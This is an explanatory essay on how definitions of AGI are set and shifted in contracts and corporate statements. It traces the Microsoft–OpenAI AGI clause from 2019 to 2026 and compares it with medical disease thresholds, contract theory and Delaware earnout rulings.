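# How AGI Thresholds Are Redefined in Contracts, Laws and Company Claims, and What Medicine's Experience Shows

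## What an AGI threshold is and how one can be moved

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for AI that matches or exceeds people at most kinds of mental work. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, licensed its technology to Microsoft, its biggest investor, under an agreement that for several years depended on whether AGI had arrived. In 2023, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI's six-member board will decide when we've attained AGI*, OpenAI stated on its website that its board would determine when the company had "attained AGI", and that Microsoft's licences would not cover such a system.

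A threshold separates what counts as a case of something from what does not. It can be a pass mark, a blood-pressure reading, a sum of money or a board's judgment. It becomes a trigger when a contract, law or policy attaches a consequence to it. AGI was a trigger in Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI until April 2026, when the two companies stopped tying their payments to it. Related thresholds also act as triggers in statutes and in AI companies' own safety rules. People who gain or lose depending on whether a threshold is met often help to write, apply or drop it.

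### The Charter's definition, word by word

The best-known definition of AGI comes from OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles published in 2018, which defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, found the text unchanged since at least March 2019. Nearly every word can be read in more than one way, so the meaning is much less settled.

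"Most economically valuable work" could be measured by jobs, tasks, hours or wages, and the choice can determine whether a system meets the threshold. Suppose an economy has ten jobs, four at desks that pay $100,000 a year and six manual ones that pay $50,000. A system that does all four desk jobs better than people covers 40% of the jobs but 57% of the wages ($400,000 out of $700,000), so it meets the threshold only if "most" refers to wages rather than jobs. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, told Information Age in September 2026 that the phrase contains a value judgment, because what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. She said it favours productivity over things like care or ethical judgment.

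Which work is valuable also changes over time. When machines do a task cheaply, its price tends to fall and it makes up less of what the economy values, so the threshold can move further away as systems approach it. Some forecasters deal with this by counting the work that existed on a fixed date. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) cites a threshold of automating more than 90% of the economic roles of 2025, based on whether automation is feasible, regardless of whether employers have adopted it. OpenAI set no date in its Charter and did not say whether feasibility is enough.

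"Humans" is just as open to interpretation. Aguilera Briones notes that it could mean a typical adult, someone well educated, a specialist in the field or all of humanity together, and each gives a different threshold. It is easy to beat the median adult at drafting a merger agreement, because the median adult cannot draft one, but harder to beat practising lawyers. "Outperform" could mean better, faster, cheaper or some mixture.

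The term "highly autonomous" has no defined scale. In *Three Observations*, an essay from early 2025, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman imagined a software agent that could handle tasks "up to a couple of days long" but would need a lot of human supervision. Whether a thousand such agents are "highly autonomous" depends on how often a person may step in. The Charter also uses the plural "systems", while the OpenAI page that VentureBeat quoted in 2023 used "a highly autonomous system". A collection of specialised programs, such as one for tax returns and another for X-rays, might meet the plural definition but not the singular one.

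OpenAI's Charter does not say who decides whether AGI has been reached, or by what test. Two lawyers who spoke to VentureBeat in 2023 thought it unusual for a company to leave that decision to its board, though one of them, Anthony Casey of the University of Chicago, saw no legal obstacle. The current version of OpenAI's *Our structure* no longer gives the decision to the board and does not define AGI.

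Aguilera Briones graded the Charter definition on five criteria: whether people could test it, how much breadth it requires, how explicit it is about autonomy, how precisely it defines the comparison group, and how stable it is over time. It scored partial on all five, on a scale of low, partial and high. Because one author chose the criteria and did the grading, the marks are a reasoned judgment rather than a measurement.

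OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from February 2023, defines AGI more briefly as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans", and OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses the same words. Unlike the Charter's definition, this one doesn't mention work or autonomy. A model that reasons better than any person but acts only when prompted could therefore meet the shorter definition and fail the Charter's, while a fleet of narrow programs that did most of the economy's paid work might satisfy only the Charter's. Johnson objects that nobody has specified which humans AGI must be smarter than, at what, under what conditions or with what tools. OpenAI also described the first AGI as "just a point along the continuum of intelligence", which is a sensible view of the technology but hard to reconcile with a contract that requires a date.

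In *Three Observations*, Altman called AGI "a weakly defined term" and described it as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems "at human level, in many fields". This changes the earlier wording from outperforming people to matching them, and from "most" to "many". A footnote explained that he did not mean to "alter or interpret" the definitions governing the relationship with Microsoft. He conceded that the footnote seemed silly, but it shows that OpenAI kept the term's contractual meaning separate from its public one. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, restated the company's mission in terms of AGI without defining it.

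Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on the definition used, even when nobody disputes the system's abilities. Aguilera Briones used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the strong claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of six approaches to the concept of AGI, only the one that looks purely at task performance supported the claim. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) accordingly advises decision-makers to treat AGI as a family of related concepts rather than one well-defined threshold.

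### Five ways to move the line

An article in the medical journal JAMA, *Potential consequences of changing disease classifications*, lists three ways a disease classification can change. People can rewrite the formal definition or change the tests, or the implicit threshold can shift with no change on paper. An AGI threshold can change in the same ways. A threshold in a contract or policy also has someone who judges whether it has been met and a consequence for meeting it, and either can change while the definition stays the same.

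The most visible way to move a threshold is to change its wording, including any numbers in its definition. School tests provide examples. When Wisconsin lowered its bar for proficiency, it also renamed its bottom two levels from "below basic" and "basic" to "developing" and "approaching", according to Route Fifty's *Responding to post-pandemic norms, more states are lowering test standards* (2024). Oklahoma lowered its pass marks, known as cut scores, in 2024. KGOU (2024), a public radio station, reported that about 59% of fifth graders would count as proficient in English under the new marks, against 26% under the old ones, with no change in how well the children read.

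A second way to move a threshold is to keep the word and change the test behind it. In August 2025 Oklahoma's school superintendent, Ryan Walters, announced that he wanted to replace the state tests with benchmark assessments, although Jennifer Palmer of Oklahoma Watch found that his department had not formally submitted the request. Reports could have kept the word "proficient" while students qualified for it through a different exam. The AGI counterpart is a definition that reportedly entered the Microsoft contract in 2023, under which AGI would arrive once OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profit. The Charter had instead defined AGI by the work systems could do.

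A threshold can also move when a different judge decides whether it has been met. A homeowner owes a builder the last payment when the kitchen is "finished". The builder might call it finished in May and an independent surveyor not until July, even though the word in the contract is the same. In October 2025, OpenAI announced terms under which an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI it made (OpenAI, 2025).

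The consequence of reaching a threshold can change while the definition stays the same, which makes the change easy to overlook. A school might keep its pass mark at 60 but stop making pupils who fall short repeat the year. In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said jointly that their contractual definition of AGI, and the process for deciding whether anyone had reached it, remained the same. Two months later they agreed that OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft, a fixed percentage of its sales, would run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", according to OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*. Reaching AGI would therefore no longer affect those payments.

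Finally, the people in charge of a threshold can keep it vague or secret, and then they don't need to amend it. Oklahoma's education department released the 2024 scores without announcing the new thresholds, which gave families the false impression that pupils had improved sharply, according to KGOU (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin* found no public standards or independent oversight for the AGI panel. It also reports that Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, want to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and will "define what that means" when they get there, which makes the target very hard to miss. Vagueness can also have legitimate causes, since people who draft a contract about future technology cannot foresee what it will look like.

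### Strategic redefinition and honest revision

Many changes to thresholds are routine. Marianne Perie, an assessment expert who has worked with Oklahoma, told KGOU that states often reset cut scores after updating their academic standards or when a new administration takes over the schools, and both had happened in Oklahoma. Doctors revise diagnostic criteria when better tests appear. Strategic redefinition covers only changes to a threshold, its test, its judge or its consequence that a party's gain explains better than new evidence does.

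The motive for changing a threshold is seldom visible. Aguilera Briones proposes an audit of who wrote a criterion, who gains from the result, who certifies that a system has met it, what outside check exists and who may revise it. Aguilera Briones deliberately does not infer motive from benefit alone, which seems right because almost any change benefits somebody. An outsider can instead collect several observable signs and see whether they point the same way.

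Judging a change to a threshold starts with who gained from it. Timing also matters, because a change made before anyone knows the results is less suspicious than one made afterwards. Aguilera Briones treats retrospective changes as a failure, whoever makes them. Other questions are whether the people who moved the threshold had new evidence and published a reason that others could check, and whether they weighed the harms. The question about harms comes largely from medicine, where *Guidance for modifying the definition of diseases* (Doust, Vandvik and colleagues, 2017) gives panels a checklist that includes the trigger for the change, the number of people affected, and the balance of benefits and harms. The last question is who made the decision and whether they had a stake in the outcome.

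The signs only partly settle the Oklahoma case. The education department could report higher scores in 2024 and didn't explain why they were higher. But a separate commission had set the lower marks, and Perie's two ordinary reasons for a reset both applied. The lowering itself is therefore ambiguous, but the silence is much harder to defend. After reporters uncovered the change, the commission voted in 2025 to restore the old marks. In *Understanding Oklahoma's 2025 Assessment Results* (2025), state officials gave three reasons, including alignment with national benchmarks, and warned that fewer pupils would count as proficient even without a drop in achievement. The share of proficient third graders fell from 51% to 27%, according to KTOK's *Oklahoma Test Scores Down* (2025). Officials rarely choose to report a drop like that, so self-interest is a weak explanation for restoring the marks,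 though a commission whose earlier change had just been exposed had some reason to look strict.

Reading the first sign correctly depends on knowing which way a party wants the threshold to move, and for AGI even one company's preference can differ from one document to the next. Under the 2023 licence terms, a low threshold favoured OpenAI, which would have kept its most advanced systems to itself, and a high one favoured Microsoft. The Charter gives OpenAI a reason to prefer a high threshold. OpenAI pledged there to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and gave as a typical condition "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". It left the details to case-by-case agreements and did not say who would estimate the chance. A company bound by that pledge would have reason to think its rivals were still far off.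 Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to go on raising money, which would give it a reason to present the threshold to investors as close.

### Why medicine is the comparison

Medicine has dealt with this problem for decades and has kept far better records of it. Its thresholds are mostly numbers, so the effect of a change can be calculated. In *The Impact of Definitions of Disease on Overdiagnosis*, Tikkinen, Halme and colleagues (2025) calculated that 14% of American adults have a systolic blood pressure above 140, while 27% have one above 130. Expert panels publish their revisions, usually with a rationale, and researchers have studied the panels' finances. In *Expanding Disease Definitions in Guidelines and Expert Panel Ties to Industry*, Moynihan, Cooke and colleagues (2013) counted members' declared links to drug and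 device companies, while noting that a link does not prove bias. The analogy is weakest on evidence. A panel that lowers a blood-pressure threshold can follow the people it has newly labelled and see whether treatment prevents strokes, but nobody has yet named an outcome that would show whether an AGI threshold is in the right place.

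## What contract theory and court rulings say about vague milestones

People regularly sign contracts that depend on events they can't define. Economists have been trying to explain this since the 1980s, and judges in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, have had to decide what legal force such terms have in disputes over billions of dollars.

### Why parties sign terms they cannot define

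Economists call a contract incomplete if it leaves some contingencies out. Nobody can foresee them all, and writing them all down would cost too much. Hart and Moore's *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (1988) adds a narrower reason, which is that the parties may be unable to describe an event precisely enough for a court to verify later whether it happened. Much of the theory depends on the difference between an observable event, which both parties can see, and a verifiable one, which they can also prove to an outsider. For example, two business partners may both know that one of them stopped trying in March but be unable to prove it to a judge.

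Suppose an investor promises a laboratory $100 million if its software "reasons like a scientist". Both sides privately agree that it does, but the investor refuses to pay. A judge who can't tell is equally likely to rule either way, and a trial costs each side $10 million. The laboratory can expect $40 million from suing (half of $100 million, less its costs) and the investor can expect to lose $60 million, so both do better by settling for around $50 million. But they would reach the same settlement if the software had failed, because the judge would still be guessing. The payment therefore doesn't reward success, and a laboratory that foresees this has less reason to work toward the milestone.

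When a payment depends on an event that a court cannot verify, contract theory predicts that a party that can gain by denying the event will do so and then bargain. It also predicts that parties who expect this will replace the event they care about with one that a court can check, even if it is a poor substitute. The reported $100 billion profit test for AGI fits the second prediction, since accountants can measure profit.

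Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole challenged this theory in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*. They argued that if both parties know the truth, a contract can include a game that makes them reveal it (summarised by the economics blog antidismal, 2012). In a simple version, the laboratory may challenge an investor who denies that the software works. The investor must then pay a fine and choose whether to buy the software at a price worth paying only if it works. The laboratory keeps the fine if the investor buys, but pays a fine for a false challenge if the investor declines. When the fines are large enough, neither side gains by lying.

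Commercial contracts rarely include fines triggered by a challenge. One difficulty is that the parties can agree to drop the fines once a challenge begins, which weakens the threat. Hart and Moore replied in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) with a model meant to make incomplete contract theory rigorous. Tirole's 1999 survey of the debate described a divide between economists who build simple models to capture reality and those who worry about the models' foundations.

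Parties may also choose vagueness when they could be precise. Bernheim and Whinston (1998), in *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity*, argued that once some parts of a deal are unverifiable, it is often best to leave other, verifiable parts unspecified. For example, a company that hires a contractor to write software may be able to judge the quality of the code but not prove it in court. The contract could promise a fixed amount of follow-up work, but then the contractor would get that work however bad the code was. Leaving follow-up work open lets the company offer it only if the code is good. Rasmusen, another economist, describes the omitted term as a threat that protects a party who could otherwise be exploited.

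The threat works only if the party holding it would carry it out. Vagueness should therefore suit partners who will keep needing each other. It should work badly in a company takeover, where the sellers hand over the business on the first day and have nothing left to withhold.

### Johnson & Johnson and Auris

In many takeovers, the buyer pays part of the price, called an earnout, only if the business later reaches agreed milestones. Because the buyer then runs the business and largely controls whether it reaches them, sellers usually ask for milestones that outsiders can confirm and a promise that the buyer will try to reach them.

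When Johnson & Johnson (J&J) bought Auris Health, a maker of surgical robots, in 2019, it paid $3.4 billion at once and promised up to $2.35 billion more for ten milestones: eight clearances from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and two sales targets. Each clearance had to come through "510(k) premarket notification", the FDA's quicker route for devices that closely resemble one already on sale. J&J also promised "commercially reasonable efforts" to win the clearances, which the agreement defined by J&J's usual practice for its own "priority" devices. The agreement barred J&J from acting with the intention of avoiding a payment. J&J paid none of the $2.35 billion, and the sellers sued.

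In *Fortis Advisors LLC v. Johnson & Johnson* (2024), the Delaware Court of Chancery awarded the sellers of Auris more than $1 billion. The judge found that J&J had worked against the milestones almost from the start. Within days of closing the deal, J&J made Auris's main robot, iPlatform, compete with an in-house rival, which took more than 80 Auris staff off their planned work. It then decided to combine the two robots, although it forecast a year's delay. When the chief executive asked why the combined robot was worth less than the two separately, the finance chief replied that the valuation improved "when you consider what will also happen with [the] contingent payment".

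J&J appealed, arguing that the agreement let it weigh ten factors, including profitability, when it decided how hard to try. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (LeGrow, 2026) because it would have left the word "priority" with no meaning. J&J had never treated Velys, its own orthopaedic robot and the only comparable priority device, that way. The factors did leave J&J some discretion over how to pursue a milestone. For a different Auris robot, J&J spent time trying and failing to persuade the FDA that another clinical trial was unnecessary. The trial judge called that effort flawed but reasonable, because J&J had at least been trying to reach the milestone.

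J&J won on the wording of the largest clearance milestone, worth $400 million. The milestone required clearance through an FDA route called 510(k), but after the deal closed the FDA decided that new robots like iPlatform would have to use a different route, called De Novo. The trial judge had treated De Novo approval as equivalent under the implied covenant of good faith, which lets Delaware judges fill gaps in a contract. LeGrow found no gap, because the agreement named 510(k) for every clearance, the FDA had warned Auris before signing that the route might be unavailable, and the parties could have written "or any successor" but didn't. The ruling cut the award by $300 million, because the trial judge had put the chance of reaching the milestone at 75%. The rest stood, including about $61 million for fraud by J&J's chief executive, who had presented another milestone as nearly certain without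 disclosing a patient's death in a related study. Selendy Gay (2026), the sellers' law firm, put the final judgment at about $811 million.

The 510(k) milestone complicates the advice to be precise. Its wording was verifiable, yet it cost the sellers $300 million when the regulator changed its procedure. Bolton's *Covenant of Good Faith & The Economics of Contracts* quotes the economist Benjamin Klein's point that one party can exploit the other through court enforcement of an explicit term.

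LeGrow's closest precedent is a 1998 case about a change of technology. A partner had agreed not to compete in "Cellular Service", which the contract defined by the federal licences of the time. Regulators later created a new class of wireless licence, and the court refused to extend the old term to cover it, even if nobody had foreseen the new service. Parties who define a technology by current categories may therefore be bound by that definition after the categories change.

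### Alexion and Syntimmune

Alexion, a drug company, bought Syntimmune in 2018 for $400 million up front and up to $800 million more for meeting eight milestones. The earliest milestone, worth $130 million, required a "successful" Phase 1 trial of an antibody injected under the skin. Phase 1 trials mainly test a drug's safety. The parties set their own five criteria for success, and disagreed about two of them.

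One criterion called for data that would support "weekly or less frequent" injections in long-term studies of the drug's safety and efficacy. The sellers thought this concerned only how often patients would need a dose. Alexion argued that the data also had to show that the drug was ready for a long-term study. Zurn (2024), in *Shareholder Representative Services LLC v. Alexion Pharmaceuticals, Inc*, found both readings reasonable and turned to the negotiating history. Alexion had repeatedly tried to add a requirement that the drug be ready for later trials, and Syntimmune had refused. Zurn therefore adopted the sellers' reading and awarded the $130 million. One of Syntimmune's staff had earlier called the milestones "quite vague", and another staff message compared the draft to the work of "a lawyer trying to define something that he does not understand".

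The other disputed criterion required that patients' immune reactions to the drug have no "meaningful impact" on certain measurements. Alexion's own August 2022 study report had found "no impact". In May 2023, less than two months before the trial, Alexion reissued the report with only the word "impact" changed, to "reduction", so that it no longer matched the contract. Zurn gave the new version no weight. This is an unusually clear case of a party adjusting the evidence for a threshold after learning what the threshold was worth, although Zurn made no finding about motive.

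For the other seven milestones, Alexion had promised the efforts typical of similar drug companies. This outward-facing standard differs from J&J's, which was based on the buyer's own practices. No real competitor was in the same position as Alexion, so Zurn had to consider what a hypothetical one would have done. She ruled that Alexion had breached its promise by ending the programme in December 2021. She found that the decision was influenced by the $500 million in annual savings that Alexion's new owner, AstraZeneca, had promised investors.

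The sellers could not recover the full $670 million attached to those milestones, because the drug might have failed anyway. In a second ruling, Zurn (2025) multiplied each payment by the probability of reaching its milestone, discounted for time, and arrived at about $181 million. The sellers later lost a smaller dispute and owed Alexion about $11 million for drug supplies that did not meet manufacturing standards. The Court of Chancery has since settled on a method for calculating interest, according to Law360's *Chancery Sets Hybrid Interest Formula In Alexion Merger Fight*. The Delaware Supreme Court does not appear to have reviewed these rulings.

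### How well the predictions hold

Both cases support the prediction that a buyer who controls a milestone will be tempted to let it fail. They are weaker evidence of how often buyers give in, because disputes that reach trial are not a random sample of takeovers, and buyers win some of them. Astellas, a Japanese drug company, defeated a $115 million claim in March 2026 (Pierson Ferdinand, *Court Of Chancery Rules Astellas Not Obligated To Pay $115 Million*, 2026). The founder of the software company Saama also failed in a claim for nearly $68 million (Law360, *Catching Up With Delaware's Chancery Court*). In August 2026 a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit accusing Bristol Myers Squibb of slowing a cancer drug's approval to avoid paying more than $6 billion (Dunleavy, *It's BMS vs. Celgene investors once more*, 2026). The ruling allows the case to proceed but does not establish that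 the company did so.

The rulings also suggest that economists draw the line between verifiable and unverifiable too sharply. Judges decided what counted as a "priority" effort and whether an antibody trial had succeeded, though both questions at first looked too technical to settle. This was slow and expensive. In the Auris case, the parties produced over 1.5 million documents and called 32 witnesses, and the final judgment came more than five years after the complaint. Whether a court can verify an event seems to depend largely on how much the parties will spend and whether anyone kept records.

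### Who can act as judge

A contract can avoid some of that expense by naming someone to decide whether a milestone has been reached. The cheapest choice is one of the parties. Delaware law limits that party's freedom even when the contract appears to leave it unlimited. In a 1948 case that LeGrow cites, a contract let an underwriter cancel a sale in its "absolute judgment", but the court still required honesty and good faith. That requirement protects the other party against a dishonest decision, but much less against an honest mistake or a self-serving view that the decider sincerely holds. Under the arrangement OpenAI described in 2023, its board would have made this kind of decision.

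Joint approval prevents either party from deciding alone, but it gives each a veto. If reaching the milestone would cost one party a billion dollars, that party can withhold its signature. The parties then usually renegotiate, as Hart and Moore's theory would lead one to expect, and the side that prefers the current arrangement has the advantage.

An outside expert has no stake in the result but needs a standard to apply. In the Alexion dispute over drug supplies, the parties' experts "diverged along party lines", according to Zurn (2026), so the court appointed its own expert, Robert Sharpnack. He could compare the manufacturing records with the FDA's rules and guidance, and he found several unapproved changes. Zurn reserved for herself the question of what the contract's phrase "in all material respects" meant. The sellers, who stood to lose, still attacked Sharpnack's expertise and methods.

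A standing committee decides many cases over several years, so it can build up precedents and has a reputation to protect. The best-developed example is in credit default swaps, which work like insurance against a borrower's failure to repay. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller pays out if the borrower has a "credit event", such as bankruptcy, a missed payment or certain kinds of debt restructuring. Since 2009, regional Determinations Committees set up under the rules of the industry's trade body, the International Swaps and Derivatives Association, have decided whether a credit event has occurred. Their decisions apply across the market, so two contracts on the same borrower can't get different results.

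A full committee has fifteen voting members: ten dealer banks and five investment firms, such as hedge funds and asset managers. At least twelve members (80%) must agree that a credit event has or hasn't occurred, so the ten dealers can't decide alone and any four members can block a decision. A deadlocked question goes to three outside reviewers. If at least 60% of the committee had favoured one answer, all three reviewers must agree to overturn it. Otherwise, two are enough.

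Critics object that the members trade the contracts they rule on. A bank that has sold protection on a company loses money if the committee finds a credit event, and the rules don't require it to step aside. The committees publish how each member voted but not each member's positions, so outsiders can't check whether the two match. Defenders reply that few people without positions understand the market well enough to judge, and that members' interests often conflict with one another.

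During Greece's 2012 debt restructuring, the European committee voted unanimously on 1 March that no credit event had occurred, even though Greece was asking private lenders to give up more than half of what it owed them. Many investors thought this made the insurance worthless. On 9 March, after Greece used new legal powers to force the remaining lenders to take part, the committee voted unanimously that a credit event had occurred. The second decision followed a change in facts that mattered under the written definition, and dealers and investors voted together both times. Self-interest is therefore a weak explanation for this case, though the case doesn't settle the general complaint.

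### What the cases cannot show about AGI

No court appears to have ruled on what AGI means, including in Elon Musk's litigation against OpenAI. The Alexion case suggests that a Delaware judge would probably start with the contract's words and, if they support two reasonable readings, look at drafts and emails from the negotiations. But a contract about AGI might fall under another state's law or send disputes to private arbitrators.

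Takeover milestones can also rely on outside decisions and records that don't exist for AGI. The FDA either clears a device or doesn't, and Auris and J&J could rely on that even while they disagreed about almost everything else. No regulator certifies AGI. Zurn could estimate damages because drug developers keep records of how often trials succeed, but nobody has a comparable record of attempts to build AGI. A committee on AGI like those for credit default swaps would have no past decisions to follow, and the expert panel that OpenAI announced in 2025 would have had none either.

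The theory is harder to apply to AI contracts because AI companies and their investors often depend on each other for years. Under Bernheim and Whinston's argument, an undefined AGI term might have been useful to both sides, since each could use it as leverage against the other. Takeover cases can't test that idea because the sellers had already given up their leverage.

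## The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI, 2019 to 2026

Microsoft and OpenAI needed each other for years, so their agreement is a good test of whether an undefined AGI term works as leverage. The AGI clause set out how the two companies' rights would change once AGI arrived. The companies rewrote it in 2023 and October 2025, and removed its effect on payments in April 2026. The 2019 contract became public as a court exhibit, and the companies published summaries of the 2025 and 2026 terms. Neither has published the 2023 agreement, so most of what outsiders know about it comes from journalists who saw documents or spoke to unnamed people involved.

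### 2019: a licence for "pre-AGI" technology

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI (2019) announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" and make Microsoft its preferred partner for selling them. The announcement described AGI as a system able to master a field "to the world-expert level", and to master more fields than any one person.

The 2019 contract defined AGI by the work a system could do, whereas OpenAI's public definition that year was based on expertise. The contract became public in May 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Lopatto and Field (2026), covering the trial for The Verge, reported that the 36-page agreement defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". This is the Charter's wording with "systems" made singular, a change that might have ruled out a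 collection of specialised programs.

Microsoft's executives had few reservations about the clause at the time because industry insiders thought AGI was a fantasy, according to The Information, a technology news site. The expected cost of promising to give up a licence if AGI arrives depends on how likely AGI seems. For a licence worth $10 billion, that cost is $100 million if the chance of AGI is 1%, and $3 billion if the chance is 30%. The clause could therefore become thirty times as expensive to Microsoft with no change to its wording.

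Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified at the Musk trial about what the company got for its money. According to Piedmont Exedra (2026), Microsoft received an exclusive licence, OpenAI's "know-how" and several streams of income, but under the early agreements it had no stake in technology developed after AGI. It also won the right to place 20 of its employees inside OpenAI. Those employees might have been able to tell whether OpenAI had built AGI, but they would have had a hard time proving it to a judge. In contract theory's terms, AGI could have been observable to both companies without being verifiable.

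### 2023: the board's decision and "sufficient AGI"

Microsoft invested another $10 billion in 2023, and the companies signed new terms. WIRED reported three parts of the arrangement in 2025. OpenAI's board could declare that the company had reached AGI as its Charter defined it, and if Microsoft disagreed, it could only contest the declaration by suing. A second test, "sufficient AGI", depended on profit, and Microsoft had to approve any finding that OpenAI had met it. Microsoft also could not use OpenAI's technology to pursue AGI itself.

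The board's role is the best documented of the three parts because OpenAI described it on its website. Fortune (2024) was still reporting it in May 2024. The evidence for the other two parts comes from press reports. The ban on pursuing AGI must have been hard to apply, since any work that made OpenAI's models more capable could arguably have counted as pursuing it.

The profit test became public in December 2024, when The Information described documents that OpenAI had given investors. Willison quotes a passage saying that OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. The documents put those profits at about $100 billion. That amount came from the cap OpenAI's for-profit arm set on investors' earnings and does not measure how well a system reasons or works.

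Judging whether OpenAI's systems had the "ability to generate" the profit required a forecast. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. If its systems looked able to earn $10 billion a year for ten years, OpenAI could still have argued that they met the test. Microsoft could have answered that a plan to earn the money did not amount to an ability to earn it. An accountant could settle the question only once OpenAI had earned the money.

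The profit threshold may not have been fixed either. GeekWire reported from the trial that a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board projected a $92 billion return on its $13 billion investment. A footnote showed that return growing by 20% a year from 2025, which would bring it to about $191 billion after four increases. If the profit test followed the investors' maximum returns, as the quoted passage suggests, the profit required for AGI would have risen at the same rate without any amendment.

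Press accounts disagree about how the two tests fitted together. The Decoder's summary treats profit as an extra condition on top of outperforming people at most valuable work, while WIRED describes two separate definitions, one for the board to apply and one that needed Microsoft's approval. Microsoft could veto a declaration of AGI if OpenAI had to satisfy both tests, but could only go to court if the board's declaration was enough. The Decoder also cites a source who said Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, which is hard to reconcile with the board being able to cut off access sooner.

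Whichever account is right, the companies kept the word "AGI" but changed the test for it in 2023. They also gave Microsoft a say in whether the new test was met. They kept both changes private, so the public still had the Charter's definition while investors had a different one.

### The paper OpenAI did not publish

In June 2025 Kylie Robison reported in WIRED on an unpublished OpenAI paper, "Five Levels of General AI Capabilities" (summarised in eDiscovery Today, *Definition of Artificial General Intelligence Key to OpenAI & Microsoft Rift*, 2025). The paper set out a five-level scale for classifying AI systems and avoided a single definition of AGI, on the grounds that the term was too vague and too all-or-nothing. A September 2024 version placed most of OpenAI's models at the first level, roughly that of a capable beginner, with some approaching the second, where a system can do tasks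 that take a trained expert about an hour.

Unnamed people familiar with the matter told WIRED that OpenAI held the paper back partly because of its dealings with Microsoft. If OpenAI had published a scale that put its own models near the bottom, its board would have found it awkward to declare AGI soon afterwards, and Microsoft's lawyers could have used the paper as evidence against the declaration. In the Alexion case, a buyer's internal study report similarly weakened its position at trial.

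OpenAI told WIRED that the five levels had been an early attempt to name stages of AI capability and that the document was not a scientific research paper. A company may well shelve an early draft because it isn't good enough. The anonymous sources' account could also be true, since a draft can be both weak and inconvenient. The episode is suggestive evidence that OpenAI had a commercial reason to keep its measure of progress vague, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI shelved the draft for that reason.

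### October 2025: an expert panel and longer rights

Late in 2024, OpenAI was reportedly considering dropping the clause to win more investment from Microsoft, according to Windows Central's *Is AGI finally in OpenAI's grasp?* In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a more conventional company and needed Microsoft's consent. Landymore's *Nonsensical Benchmark Hacking* described a relationship so strained that OpenAI was reportedly considering an antitrust complaint against Microsoft, its largest backer. Microsoft reportedly doubted that OpenAI could reach AGI at all. Nadella used the phrase "nonsensical benchmark hacking" to criticise companies that award themselves an AGI milestone.

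The two companies settled on 28 October 2025. Under the terms that OpenAI published, an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI, so OpenAI's board no longer had the last word. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 and would now include models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Microsoft could also pursue AGI alone or with other partners. Previously, it reportedly could not use OpenAI's technology to do so. If it used that technology before anyone declared AGI, its models would be subject to limits on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. OpenAI gave no figure for those limits but said they were well above the size of the systems used to train the leading models of the time.

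A verified declaration of AGI would still have three effects. It would end OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft, and it would end Microsoft's exclusive rights, which lasted only "until Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)". Microsoft would also lose its research rights when the panel verified AGI or at the end of 2030, whichever came first. Those rights covered the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its models, and models it builds only for internal or research use. Microsoft would keep the architecture and weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) of OpenAI's other models regardless. The limit on research rights may have been a larger concession by Microsoft than it looks, because an AI company's strongest systems are often ones it has not released.

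The companies had changed who would decide whether AGI had arrived and most of the consequences of its arrival, but perhaps not the definition. Although the panel was described as independent, it would act only after OpenAI made a declaration, so OpenAI still controlled when the question came up. Nothing in the published terms would have sent the matter to the panel if Microsoft had wanted a ruling that AGI had not arrived, or if OpenAI had preferred to stay silent while its models improved.

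The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* found that the companies had not disclosed any panel members, criteria or definition of AGI. Neither company appears to have named a panel member since. The published terms also don't cover how the companies would choose members, how many votes a finding would need or whether either side could appeal. By contrast, the committees that rule on credit default swaps have published voting rules and send deadlocks to outside review.

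Commentators disagreed about which company had won. Fortune (2025) thought Microsoft had "extracted significant concessions", including a 27% stake worth about $135 billion. The new terms also removed the cap on Microsoft's investment returns, according to GeekWire. Field (2025), in *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, argued that the deal left OpenAI under more pressure than before to reach AGI. OpenAI gained the freedom to develop some products with other companies, and Microsoft lost its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, but OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

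### 2026: the payments no longer depend on AGI

On 27 February 2026, the day OpenAI announced new funding and partners, including Amazon, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for judging it remained the same (OpenAI, 2026). The statement didn't give the definition, and the 2019 contract was not yet public, so readers could not tell whether the definition came from the Charter, the profit test or some newer text.

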